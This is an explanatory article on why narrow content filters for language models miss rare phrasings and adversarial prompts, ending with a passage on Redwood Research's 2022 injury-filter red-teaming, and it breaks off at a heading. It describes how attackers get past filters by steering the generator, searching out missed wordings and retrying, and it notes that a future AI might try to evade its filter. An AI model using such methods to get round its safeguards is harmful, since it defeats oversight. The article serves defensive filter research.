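# Why narrow content filters miss rare phrasings and adversarial prompts

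## What a narrow content filter does and how its failures are counted

A content filter is a program that checks a language model's input or output and blocks whatever it classifies as forbidden. A narrow filter covers a single category, such as descriptions of injury or instructions for making a weapon. Developers usually run one alongside the model's own safety training, so that the filter can catch requests that get past the training. Most such filters are classifiers, models that learn from labelled examples to separate forbidden text from permitted text. They can score almost perfectly on ordinary test data and still miss forbidden text that is worded unusually, or a prompt written to defeat them.

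### The parts of a filter

The filter checks text written by a language model, called the generator. A classifier gives each text a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely it is to belong to the forbidden category. The filter blocks texts that score above a threshold and accepts the rest. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known research case of such a filter, in which a generator proposes the next sentence of a story and a classifier rejects sentences in which somebody gets hurt.

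Some filters are language models that return only a verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", without a score. *TWGuard* (2026) estimates a score from the probability that the model assigned to the first token (a word or piece of a word) of its verdict. Evaluators can then vary the threshold on that estimate to see how the filter would behave if it were stricter or more lenient.

Filters also differ in which text they check. An input filter checks the prompt. If it classifies the prompt as unsafe, the user gets a standard refusal and the generator never receives the prompt. An output filter checks the generator's answer, and can do so as the generator produces it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an output filter built for Anthropic that computes a new score at every token and stops the answer once a score passes the threshold.

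Filters that read the prompt and the answer separately can miss harmful answers that look harmless without the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore used an exchange filter, which reads the two together. It needed about 50% more computing than the two separate filters combined, so they put a less compute-intensive filter in front of it and passed on only the exchanges that this first filter flagged, about 10% of traffic. The first filter can mistakenly flag many harmless exchanges because its flags only send them to the exchange filter and don't themselves cause refusals.

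A filter makes two kinds of error, misses and false alarms. The miss rate is the share of forbidden texts it lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of permitted texts it blocks. Lowering the threshold blocks more of both forbidden and permitted text, so misses fall and false alarms rise. A filter that blocked everything would have no misses and a false alarm rate of 100%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, the usual way to show this trade-off, plots the share of forbidden texts caught against the false alarm rate at every threshold.

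Comparing filters on only one of the two rates is therefore misleading. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard, an open filter from Meta, rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, while two research detectors rejected far fewer: GradSafe rejected three and JBShield rejected one. But the two detectors also stopped fewer attacks. They were more permissive, so their low false alarm rates don't show that they were better filters.

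A threshold also does not carry over from one set of forbidden texts to another. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports tests of an input filter on two published collections of harmful prompts. Prompts in one collection scored much higher on average than those in the other, so a threshold that looked highly effective on the first could protect less well on the second. In the same tests, any response delivered to a prompt labelled harmful counted as a failure, even if the response was of no use for causing harm. An evaluator who counted only responses that were useful for causing harm might report a lower miss rate for the same filter.

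### Why a rare category is awkward

Prevalence is the share of all texts that belong to the forbidden category before any filtering. It is often tiny for the categories that developers worry about most. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) roughly estimates that 0.01% of messages contain possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.03% contain signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.05% contain indicators of suicidal thinking. OpenAI tries to detect these three categories but does not forbid them.

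Low prevalence makes it hard to collect examples for training a filter. A random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about one example of a category with a prevalence of 0.01%, far too few to train on, so developers enrich the training set. Ziegler and colleagues selected story passages that were likely to lead to injury, which raised the share of injurious examples from 2.4% in an unselected sample to about 10%. They then repeated the injurious examples up to five times in training. Sharma and colleagues had a language model write both harmful and harmless examples from a list of rules, then translated and paraphrased them to produce more.

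Enriching the training set with forbidden texts makes the classifier's scores too high for traffic where such texts are rarer. Suppose a classifier learns from a set that is half forbidden and gives some text a score of 0.5, meaning even odds. Where only 2.4% of texts are forbidden, the same evidence supports a probability of about 2.4%, so developers have to choose the threshold again for the traffic the filter will handle. Enrichment is also limited to forbidden texts that people know how to find or that a model can write on request, so an odd phrasing that nobody thought to look for stays as scarce as before.

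When a forbidden category is rare, even a low false alarm rate can also make most of a filter's blocks wrong. If the category has a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, a million texts contain 10 forbidden ones and 999,990 permitted ones. A filter with a false alarm rate of 0.1% wrongly blocks about 1,000 of the permitted texts and correctly blocks at most 10 forbidden ones. Its precision, the share of its blocks that are correct, is therefore at most about 1%.

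This problem first arose in computer security. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small site that logs a million events a day, 20 of them from break-ins. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, only about 2% of the alarms would be real, even if the detector caught every break-in. For two-thirds of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 1 in 100,000. Axelsson doubted that any detector could reach that rate while still catching most intrusions, and he expected that the person on duty would soon learn to ignore the alarms. Later measurements partly support him. According to *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), Yang and colleagues observed between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day at a working security centre, and 0.01% of them were true attacks. However, another 27% were unsuccessful attempts, so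 a good part of the alerts outside that 0.01% were not noise.

Ordinary test sets hide the effect of prevalence on precision. If half the texts in a test are forbidden, a filter that misses nothing and has a false alarm rate of 0.1% reaches a precision of 99.9%. If only 1 in 100,000 texts is forbidden, the same filter's precision is 1%. Its ROC curve is the same in both settings because the curve uses only the two error rates. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) points out this difference between precision and the ROC curve, citing earlier work on classifier evaluation.

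Published false alarm rates vary widely. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), Llama Guard and Google's open filter ShieldGemma each blocked more than 98% of harmful medical queries. Llama Guard also blocked 6.4% of harmless clinical queries, while ShieldGemma blocked 1.3%. If one clinical query in 1,000 were harmful, ShieldGemma would block about 13 harmless queries for every harmful one, and Llama Guard would block about 65.

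Filters for products with many users have to do better, and Sharma and colleagues made a low false alarm rate a design requirement. Their deployable version raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. To compare filters, Cunningham and colleagues set each one's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges. Their final system refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of traffic, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. If 1 in 100,000 texts belonged to the forbidden category, that rate would still mean about 500 wrong blocks per million texts, against at most 10 correct ones. Developers who want few wrong refusals have to keep the threshold high, which lets more forbidden text through.

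### What gets through when the system tries again

When a block leads to a refusal, each false alarm leaves a user without an answer. A system can avoid this with rejection sampling, which draws new texts from the generator until the filter accepts one. A false alarm then requires only an extra draw, which is why Ziegler and colleagues could run their filter at a false alarm rate of about 25% with little effect on the quality of the stories.

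The number of interest is then the failure rate after filtering, the share of delivered texts that are forbidden. For a single prompt it follows from three quantities. Let b be the share of forbidden texts among those the generator produces for that prompt, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate. Every draw has one of four outcomes, with these probabilities:

- forbidden and accepted: b·m
- forbidden and blocked: b(1 − m)
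- permitted and accepted: (1 − b)(1 − f)
- permitted and blocked: (1 − b)f

The system throws away every blocked draw, so whatever it delivers was accepted. The forbidden share of accepted draws is

**failure rate = b·m / (b·m + (1 − b)(1 − f))**

The formula is easier to understand in terms of odds. Before filtering, the odds that a text is forbidden are b to 1 − b. Filtering multiplies those odds by m / (1 − f), whatever the prompt. With m = 0.1% and f = 25%, the factor is 1/750. These illustrative values are close to what Ziegler and colleagues measured on ordinary story text, where their first classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injurious passages and wrongly flagged 25.5% of the harmless ones.

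An ordinary prompt might yield forbidden text 2% of the time, or odds of 1 to 49. The filter cuts those odds 750-fold, to 1 to 36,750, so about one delivered text in 37,000 is forbidden. Another prompt might steer the generator so strongly that 99% of its completions are forbidden, or odds of 99 to 1. The filter is equally accurate here and cuts the odds by the same factor, to 99 to 750, but about 12% of delivered texts are forbidden.

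| Forbidden share of the generator's texts (b) | Chance that the filter accepts a draw | Failure rate after filtering | Requests with no answer after 100 draws | Requests that end in a forbidden text, with the 100-draw limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 73.5% | 1 in 37,000 | almost none | 1 in 37,000 |
| 50% | 37.6% | 1 in 750 | almost none | 1 in 750 |
| 90% | 7.6% | 1.2% | 0.04% | 1.2% |
| 99% | 0.8% | 12% | 43% | 7% |

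In the last row, the system needs about 118 draws on average before the filter accepts a text. A real system would stop sooner; Ziegler and colleagues stopped at 100. With that limit, 43% of requests with the steering prompt get no answer, and the chance that a request ends in a forbidden text drops from 12% to about 7%. Of the texts that the system delivers, 12% are still forbidden. Refusing after the first block would be safer here, since only 0.1% of requests would then produce a forbidden text. Redrawing avoids wrongly refusing users, but it also gives the generator up to a hundred chances to produce a forbidden text that the filter misses.

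A few such prompts can dominate an average. If one prompt in 1,000 is the 99% kind and the others are ordinary, that one prompt accounts for about 70% of expected failures, even with the limit of 100 draws. A test on a few hundred typical prompts would probably not include it.

The example makes the filter look better than it may be by assuming a 0.1% miss rate for every prompt, when real miss rates vary with the wording. If the forbidden completions of an otherwise ordinary prompt used a phrasing that the filter misses half the time, the failure rate for that prompt would rise from 1 in 37,000 to about 1 in 75.

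### Ordinary text and chosen text

A miss rate of 0.1% thus always applies to a particular body of text, usually in-distribution data, which come from the same sources as the training set and are collected in the same way. Distribution shift is a difference between the texts a filter was trained on and those it processes in use. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) distinguish two forms of it. In one, the new data come from a source absent from training, as when a model trained on slides from some hospitals is used in another. In the other, every source was present in training but the proportions change, so that a group the model handles badly makes up a larger share of the data.

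Koh and colleagues assembled ten datasets with shifts of these kinds, including one of online comments that models had to classify as toxic or non-toxic. Models with standard training did substantially worse out of distribution on all ten. This does not show how common such drops are, because the researchers chose datasets that showed a drop and set aside others that did not.

Unlike shifts of this sort, which nobody intends, an adversarial example is deliberate. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology guide from the US standards institute NIST, defines it as a modified sample that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. For a text filter, the term also covers text that someone writes from scratch, provided that people would still classify it correctly. Many adversarial examples exploit a shortcut, which is a surface feature that predicts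 the label in the training data but doesn't define the category. For example, an injury filter that relies on the word "blood" will block text about a routine blood test and may allow text about a broken leg.

Developers look for such weaknesses by red-teaming, which means authorising people to make the system fail so that its failures can be measured and fixed. Retraining the classifier on the examples found, usually over several rounds, is called adversarial training. Developers of weapons filters most fear a universal jailbreak, a single prompting strategy that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a domain. Sharma and colleagues single it out because someone without expertise needs reliable answers to a long series of questions, not just one.

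An attacker can raise b by steering the generator, raise m by finding wording that the classifier misclassifies, or do both. A test on in-distribution data measures neither effect, so anyone judging a filter needs to know both how often it fails on ordinary text and how badly it fails on text chosen to defeat it.

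## Why a low average error rate does not cover rare phrasings

Learning theory gives developers a reason to trust a classifier's test score if the texts it processes in use come from the same distribution as its training and test texts, meaning that each kind of text is as likely to appear in use as in training and testing. A model's error on a large enough training set is then close to its true error, a standard result that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) take as their starting point in *A theory of learning from different domains*. A test on fresh texts from the same distribution supports this conclusion more directly. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe such a test as a contract about the model's aggregate performance on future data of the same kind. Low average error does not guarantee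 low error on any particular group of texts.

### The miss rate as a weighted sum

For forbidden texts, the average in question is the miss rate. Suppose we sort all forbidden texts by phrasing, so that each group words the forbidden content in a similar way. Let wᵢ be the share of forbidden texts that use phrasing i, and mᵢ the filter's miss rate on that phrasing. Then

**miss rate = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + w₃m₃ + …**

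The average miss rate weights each phrasing by how often it occurs, so a rare phrasing hardly affects it. If 1 forbidden text in 10,000 uses a wording that the filter always misses, that wording adds only 0.01 percentage points to the average, but anyone who uses it gets through every time. A test on 2,447 forbidden texts, the number that Ziegler and colleagues used, would have only about a 22% chance of including that wording.

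The weights in the average error rate depend on how often people use each phrasing, and they can change while the filter stays the same. If users share a wording that the filter always misses until it makes up 10% of forbidden texts, the miss rate rises to at least 10%. This is a distribution shift in which only the proportions of phrasings change.

### Phrasings that never appear in training

A filter is most likely to miss a phrasing if its training set contained no example of that phrasing. If a phrasing has frequency w among forbidden texts, a random forbidden text lacks it with probability 1 − w, so a training set of n independently drawn forbidden texts contains no example of it with probability (1 − w)ⁿ.

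| Frequency of the phrasing (w) | Chance that it is absent from 2,000 forbidden examples | From 10,000 | From 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 14% | 0.005% | almost zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 82% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 98% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.8% | 99% | 90% |

A single phrasing missing from the training set has little effect on the average error rate, but a great many can be missing. Suppose 10,000 phrasings each account for 1 in 100,000 forbidden texts, or 10% together. A training set of 10,000 forbidden examples would include only about 950 of these phrasings, and the roughly 9,050 left out would account for about 9% of forbidden texts.

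Repeating examples, as Ziegler and colleagues did, doesn't make a rare phrasing more likely to appear in the data. Repeating 2,000 texts five times still gives only 2,000 independent draws, so a phrasing with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 would be absent 82% of the time, against 37% for 10,000 separate texts. Sharma and colleagues paraphrased examples with a language model, which adds new phrasings, but they are ones the model tends to write.

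In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) builds a theory of learning around rare groups of this kind. He models each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as the many species and settings in photographs of birds. A few subpopulations are common and a long tail of them are rare, a pattern he notes is known in both text and image data. The theory assumes that a learner may be unable to predict accurately on a subpopulation until it has seen at least one example from it.

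When the training set contains exactly one example of a subpopulation, the learner has to memorise that example's label. Feldman counts a label as memorised if the model gets it right after training on the example and probably would not have otherwise. Memorising is useful if the subpopulation has a frequency of around 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, because new examples of it will keep turning up, but it is nearly useless if the subpopulation is far rarer. One example is not enough to distinguish these cases, so the learner has to memorise all such labels to keep the useful ones.

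Feldman gives an example with 50,000 training samples and 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law (the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on). About 17% of the samples are the only ones from their subpopulation. The same arithmetic implies that about 17% of new samples come from subpopulations with no training example, where even the best learner can only guess. Doubling the training set would reduce that share to about 12%.

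Feldman also shows that limiting memorisation, for example by compressing a model, can reduce accuracy more on rare groups than on common ones. He did not study filters, but this could be a concern for them because developers often want to keep them small and cheap to run.

Experiments give the theory some support. In later work with Chiyuan Zhang, Feldman found that removing memorised examples from image training sets significantly lowered accuracy. They also found test images that the model got right mainly because the training set contained one similar, unusual image. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory directly on language tasks. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), counts both sets of results as confirmation, but says it is unclear how far some of the theoretical settings apply to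 more typical datasets.

A modern text filter can do more than guess about unseen groups. It usually starts from a language model trained on a very large body of text, so it can often recognise that a new wording means the same as a familiar one. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of them. Measured miss rates suggest that filters can handle unseen phrasings too. If 9% of forbidden texts use unseen phrasings and the filter misses only 0.1% of all forbidden texts, it must be catching nearly all of the unseen phrasings. The calculation therefore shows how much a filter has to infer without examples, but neither it nor an average error rate on ordinary text shows which of those inferences will fail.

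### When the texts in use come from elsewhere

Ben-David and colleagues worked out what can still be guaranteed when the training texts and the texts in use have different distributions. They call these the source S and the target T. For any classifier h from the set of classifiers that the training method can produce,

**error of h on T ≤ error of h on S + ½·d(S, T) + λ**

An ordinary test measures the error on S. The other two terms depend on how the two distributions are related, so no test on S alone can measure them.

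The divergence d(S, T) measures how differently the available classifiers can behave on the two distributions. It is twice the largest difference, across all pairs of classifiers, between how often a pair disagrees on S and how often it disagrees on T. If two possible filters disagree on 0.2% of the source texts but on 30% of the target texts, half the divergence is at least 29.8 percentage points. The bound then allows an error of almost 30% in use, even for a filter with an error of 0.1% on its test set. The real error may be much lower, since the bound is an upper limit.

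The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of errors on S and T that any single classifier in the set can achieve. It is large when no single classifier works well on both, for example when two communities use the same words to mean different things. Ben-David and colleagues point out that in that case we can't expect training on the source alone to produce a good classifier for the target. For most content filters λ is probably small, because people can apply one definition of the category to both sets of texts.

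Developers can estimate the divergence without labelling any target texts. Roughly speaking, they train another classifier to tell source texts from target texts, and the more easily it succeeds, the larger the divergence. An estimate from samples adds a further term to the bound:

**4·√((2v·log(2k) + log(2/δ)) / k)**

Here k is the number of unlabelled texts from each distribution, v is the VC dimension (a measure of how many different labellings the set of classifiers can produce), and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With a million texts from each distribution, a VC dimension of 1,000 and a δ of 5%, this term alone is about 0.7. Large neural networks have far higher VC dimensions, so filter developers can hardly ever use the bound to calculate a meaningful limit on the error, and it is useful mainly as a list of what can go wrong.

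The bound applies to a narrow filter's overall error rate, which counts both misses and false alarms. If 1 in 100,000 texts is forbidden, a filter that blocks nothing has an error rate of 0.001%, so the bound is informative only for a mixture in which forbidden texts are a substantial share. The bound also requires a sample from the target distribution, and nobody has a sample of the attacks that people will invent after the filter is released.

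### Rules that work for the wrong reason

The bound allows for classifiers that agree on the training distribution and disagree elsewhere. Research on shortcuts explains how training selects one that fails. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the positions changed, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned the objects' positions, not their shapes.

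At least three rules would have solved the original task: checking the shape, checking the position, or counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on similar pictures can't show which rule a classifier learned. Geirhos and colleagues explain that a classifier trained to separate categories can use any feature that separates them in the dataset. They add that much larger datasets still contain shortcuts, because the biases that create them are systematic. For instance, cows usually stand on grass, so adding more cow photographs mostly adds more grass.

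Filters for narrow categories are especially prone to this problem. Everything outside the category is permitted, so a random sample of permitted text is mostly recipes, emails, homework and other text unlike the forbidden content. It contains few near-misses, meaning permitted texts that share the typical vocabulary or setting of forbidden ones. Without near-misses, a filter can separate permitted from forbidden text by vocabulary alone.

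Suppose a training set for an injury filter has 10,000 forbidden and 10,000 permitted texts. Typical injury words appear in 9,950 of the forbidden texts and 20 of the permitted ones. A rule that flags every text containing those words makes 70 errors in 20,000 texts, or 0.35%. Learning what happens to the people in the text could remove at most those 70 errors, and a large network might remove them by memorising the exceptions. Now add 2,000 permitted texts that contain injury words, such as passages about routine blood tests. The word rule then makes 2,070 errors in 22,000 texts, or 9.4%, so training strongly favours a better rule.

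Harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones reduce missed injuries as well as false alarms. A classifier that has to distinguish a blood test from a stabbing must use features other than the word "blood", and those features may also help it recognise an injury described without the usual words. Ziegler and colleagues probably gained some of this benefit by selecting story passages that were likely to lead to injury, since about 90% of the resulting examples were harmless. Their selection would not have removed every shortcut, and later tests with reworded forbidden text found that guard models still rely on surface cues.

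### Equal scores, different failures

A shortcut can be the best available rule for the training data. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, and cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks carried information about the doctors' judgement, so a classifier that ignored them would have scored worse on the test set. If a failure is structural, two classifiers trained the same way should both have it.

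D'Amour and colleagues trained models for image recognition, medical imaging, language tasks and health records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that sets a model's starting values. The resulting models scored equally well on held-out data but often differed on stress tests, which use inputs designed to check a particular behaviour. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with equivalent test scores. A good model may be among them, but the procedure has no way of selecting it over the others.

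A filter's average miss rate is the sum of its miss rates on each phrasing, weighted by how common the phrasing is. An ordinary test estimates only this average, and many different sets of miss rates can produce the same average. Two filters that each miss 0.1% of forbidden texts can miss entirely different phrasings.

Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, measured the effect in toxicity classifiers. They repeatedly trained classifiers based on RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, changing only the random seed. The versions had similar average accuracy, but the decision on about 30% of the texts depended on the seed. Human annotators had all agreed on some of these texts, so the disagreement was not limited to borderline cases. The 30% figure may not apply to current filters for weapons instructions, because they use much larger models and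 toxicity is a broader and vaguer category.

Stress tests can reveal differences that an overall score hides. In a stratified test, the evaluator splits the test set into groups and reports a score for each. For a filter, this could be the miss rate for each topic or style. In a shifted test, the evaluator uses texts from a new source or alters them all in the same way. In a contrastive test, the evaluator changes one text at a time and checks whether the classifier's verdict changes when it should not. All three tests cover only the groups, sources or changes that someone thought to include.

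### What an attacker changes

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) sorts attackers by what they are free to do. The most restricted attacker is given an input and may change it only in ways no human could notice, while a much less restricted attacker may submit anything that carries the required content.

People who want forbidden text from a language model can usually word a request however they like, provided the answer is still usable. Their best chance of getting past the filter is therefore the highest miss rate mᵢ among the phrasings that serve their purpose, regardless of each phrasing's frequency wᵢ. A phrasing that nobody has ever used has zero weight in the average miss rate, but it may be the best one available to an attacker. A developer can also cut the average miss rate tenfold by improving the filter on common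 phrasings without changing the worst case.

Even an attacker who doesn't understand the filter can get past it by trying many times. If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 1,000 attempts and 95% after 3,000. Real attempts aren't independent. Attackers who learn from the refusals may need far fewer, while those who keep repeating the same idea may never succeed, and a provider can close accounts that trigger many blocks. But the attacker has to find a phrasing that works reliably only once, and can then reuse it or pass it on to someone with no skill.

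Gilmer and colleagues observe that if attackers settle on a method before the developer trains the filter, their inputs form just another distribution, which the developer can sample and train on. An attacker who responds to the finished filter leaves no fixed distribution to sample, so the developer has to prepare for every method the attacker might use in response.

### How close rare errors can be

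An attacker can find errors that are too rare to appear in a very large random test. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) shows this in a simple case. The data were points on two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3, in a space of 500 dimensions. A network had to classify each point by the sphere it was on. After training on 50 million points, it made no errors on 20 million random test points.

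They then searched for errors, starting from random points and moving along the sphere in whatever direction made the network's answer worse. On the inner sphere, the errors they found were an average of only 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

In high dimensions, a classifier with a low error rate can still have errors close to the average point. If a classifier gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong, on a three-dimensional sphere those errors could all sit in a small cap around one pole, far from most other points. In 500 dimensions, almost the whole surface lies close to the equator, so a cap containing 1% of the surface has to reach nearly to the equator. The average point is then only about 0.1 from an error, and any other arrangement of the errors would bring them closer. Gilmer and colleagues proved that for a given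 error rate the average distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of dimensions, whatever the model.

Another of their experiments shows that ordinary training does not necessarily remove such errors. They started a simpler network with settings that classified every point correctly, then trained it. Its average loss, which training minimises, kept falling, but its worst-case loss rose sharply. After 1,000 steps, they could find adversarial examples again.

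Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, found a similar relationship in real image classifiers. They added random noise to an image and measured how often the classifier then made a mistake. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

**distance = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ)**

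where σ is the strength of the noise, μ is the error rate under noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, the distance is 0.23. A typical noisy version of a small colour image with 3,072 pixel values lies 5.54 away from the original. An error rate of 1% among those distant images thus implies an error more than 20 times closer. Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, but most of the ones that Ford and colleagues measured came close to this prediction.

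These results do not make nearby errors inevitable. The sphere theorem applies only to a classifier that makes some errors, and *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that produces an almost perfect classifier on the same spheres from a modest amount of data, even under attack. Real images also leave more room for improvement than the spheres do. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the images, and the average distance from an image to the nearest error was 6.59. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, that distance was 1.3. A network could therefore be much more robust without making fewer errors on ordinary images.

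The distances themselves do not carry over to text. A pixel can change imperceptibly, but a word is either replaced or not, and replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Ford and colleagues assume that noise leaves the correct label unchanged, but random changes to a text soon turn it into nonsense. Nobody has a natural measure of distance between texts comparable to distance on the sphere. Small distances also matter less here because someone trying to get past a filter can rewrite the whole text.

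The difference between sampling and searching does carry over. A message with 20 places where the writer could choose among three equivalent wordings has about 3.5 billion versions. If the filter missed only one version in a million, roughly 3,500 would get through, and a test on a few thousand random versions would probably find none of them. Misses may well be clustered, so that one message has many missed versions and another has none. The geometric results can't establish how often that happens. The arguments that some forbidden content must escape any text filter are based on computation and meaning, not geometry.

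## The injury-filter experiment of 2022

In 2022 Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, reported on its attempt to build a filter that would never let an injury into a language model's stories, whatever the input. The team used fictional injuries as a harmless stand-in for actions that a future AI system must not take even once. It chose injuries because people can recognise them without special training and a fairly small model can learn to do the same. Ziegler and colleagues call the general goal high-stakes reliability, which means avoiding even a single catastrophic failure in use while still doing the ordinary task well.

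The finished filter missed 2 of the 2,447 injuries in a test on ordinary story text. A member of the team then attacked it with a rewriting tool and, after about 40 minutes, got a description of a sudden and unmistakable death past it. Such a gap between average and worst-case error is possible in learning theory, and here it occurred in a working text filter.

### What counted as an injury

Each snippet in the project consisted of a three-sentence prompt from a story and a one-sentence completion. The team generated the completions with GPT-Neo, an open language model with 2.7 billion parameters, after training it further on fan fiction. Prompts could contain any amount of violence because the filter evaluated only what the completion added.

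Ziegler and colleagues told their labellers to classify a completion as injurious if its most natural reading introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or if it showed that an injury in the prompt was worse than the prompt suggested. The injury had to begin by the end of the completion and be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death counted as injuries.

Under this definition, the same sentence can be forbidden after one prompt and permitted after another. "He limped to the door" implies a new injury unless the prompt has already described a broken leg. The definition also covers hints, so a completion that reveals in passing that somebody's father died years ago is technically injurious, though few readers would call it a description of violence. Many of the project's later difficulties came from this breadth.

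More than 100 people labelled snippets, but 25 of them supplied over 95% of the labels. Labellers could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure". To make the classifier cautious, the team treated "unsure" as injurious in training. The first training set had 166,210 labelled snippets, 10% of them injurious.

To find enough injuries, the team wrote keyword rules. One rule matched the word "sliced" near a weapon and away from any food. The team then replaced the original sentence with one from the generator and had people label the result. The new sentences added variety, but the search still began with story passages that described the injury in typical words.

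An early mistake narrowed the data further. The team trained the generator on only the first part of an archive sorted by file name, so stories about Alex Rider, a teenage spy, were heavily overrepresented. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, an August 2022 podcast interview, Ziegler conceded to Filan that the test results might therefore cover only a particular kind of injury. In this project, "ordinary text" means text from that generator.

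### A threshold of 0.2%

The classifier was DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model with 304 million parameters, about a ninth as many as the generator. For each version of the filter, the team trained 25 classifiers with different random seeds and learning rates and kept the one with the lowest miss rate on held-out snippets, some of them adversarial. Including adversarial snippets lets developers choose between classifiers that score equally well on ordinary text, but only by using attacks they have already collected.

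A classifier meant to be right as often as possible would normally use a threshold of about 50%. Ziegler and colleagues wanted as few misses as possible, so they looked for the lowest threshold that did not noticeably worsen the stories. Contractors compared pairs of completions from the unfiltered generator and chose the better one or declared a tie. The team could then calculate which completions a classifier would have accepted at any threshold and how often the contractors had preferred them. A preference rate of 50% would mean that filtering had not reduced quality.

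The researchers chose the lowest threshold at which the 95% confidence interval for the preference rate stayed above 48%. That threshold was between 0.17% and 0.21%, depending on the classifier, so the filter blocked any completion that the classifier rated as having more than about a 1 in 500 chance of being injurious.

A direct test on 5,000 prompts supported the choice. People preferred the filtered completion between 49.2% and 49.6% of the time, even though the team counted it as a loss whenever the filter rejected 100 completions in a row.

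During rejection sampling, the filter blocked 50–60% of the generator's proposed completions, compared with about a quarter of random completions. The rate was higher because rejection sampling draws most often for prompts whose completions the filter keeps rejecting. The system needed an average of 2 to 2.5 draws per sentence.

Story writing suits such a strict filter because a story can continue equally well in many ways, and the generator can usually find a harmless one. Ziegler told Filan that he expected a strict threshold to reduce quality more in tasks where the output has to reach a particular result. He also thought the generator's tendency to write about Alex Rider might have lowered the quality of the unfiltered stories, making them easier for the filtered stories to match.

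### Three rounds of attack

In each round of adversarial training, developers attack the current classifier, correctly label the texts that fooled it, and train a new classifier with them. These attacks supply the rare phrasings that ordinary data lack. If the attacks cover the forbidden category well enough, training on them should remove the remaining failures.

Researchers developed much of the method on image classifiers, where a program can generate attacks by changing pixels too slightly for anyone to notice. The correct label stays the same, so nobody has to check it. Changing words in a story to get it past the classifier can also remove the injury, so a person has to read the result. Ziegler explained to Filan that if another model could reliably detect whether the injury remained, the team should have used that model as the classifier.

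The team tried to train a language model to write attacks, rewarding it for texts on which two classifiers, trained on somewhat different data, gave very different answers. The disagreement often came from a false alarm by one classifier rather than a miss by the other, and the texts had little variety. The team therefore relied on people to write the attacks, in three rounds.

In the first round, contractors wrote snippets by hand on a web page that showed the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet if its score was below 5% and they believed it was injurious. They could also write completions that the generator would be very unlikely to produce. Ziegler and colleagues allowed this because a future AI system might try to get past its filter, and they wanted to find weaknesses that the current generator would never exploit. The round produced 1,492 snippets, but the labellers judged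 only 46% of them injurious.

In the second round, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased the hand-written snippets, changing names and details while keeping the main events. The team discarded any paraphrase that the classifier blocked and continued until they had 5–10 accepted versions of each snippet. Only 21% of the 12,514 paraphrases were injurious. Many paraphrases probably lost the injury, and discarding the blocked ones would have removed many in which it was still obvious.

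In the third round, contractors used a tool to rewrite snippets that were already injurious. The tool highlighted the words likely to affect the score most and suggested plausible replacements, ranked by how much each would lower the score. The contractors' main job was to keep the injury in the text while the score fell. This round added 4,904 rewrites, 62% of them injurious.

To compare the methods, the team trained a baseline classifier on ordinary snippets alone, then three more classifiers, each adding another round of adversarial snippets to the previous training set. They kept every training set at 166,210 snippets by removing an ordinary snippet for each adversarial one added. About 11% of the final classifier's training set was adversarial.

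Many of these snippets counted as classifier failures only because of the limit used to collect them. A snippet that scored 3% was a successful attack because the submission limit was 5%, but the same classifier would have blocked it at a threshold of 0.2%. Some contractors got much lower scores, though the limit didn't require it.

### No change on ordinary text

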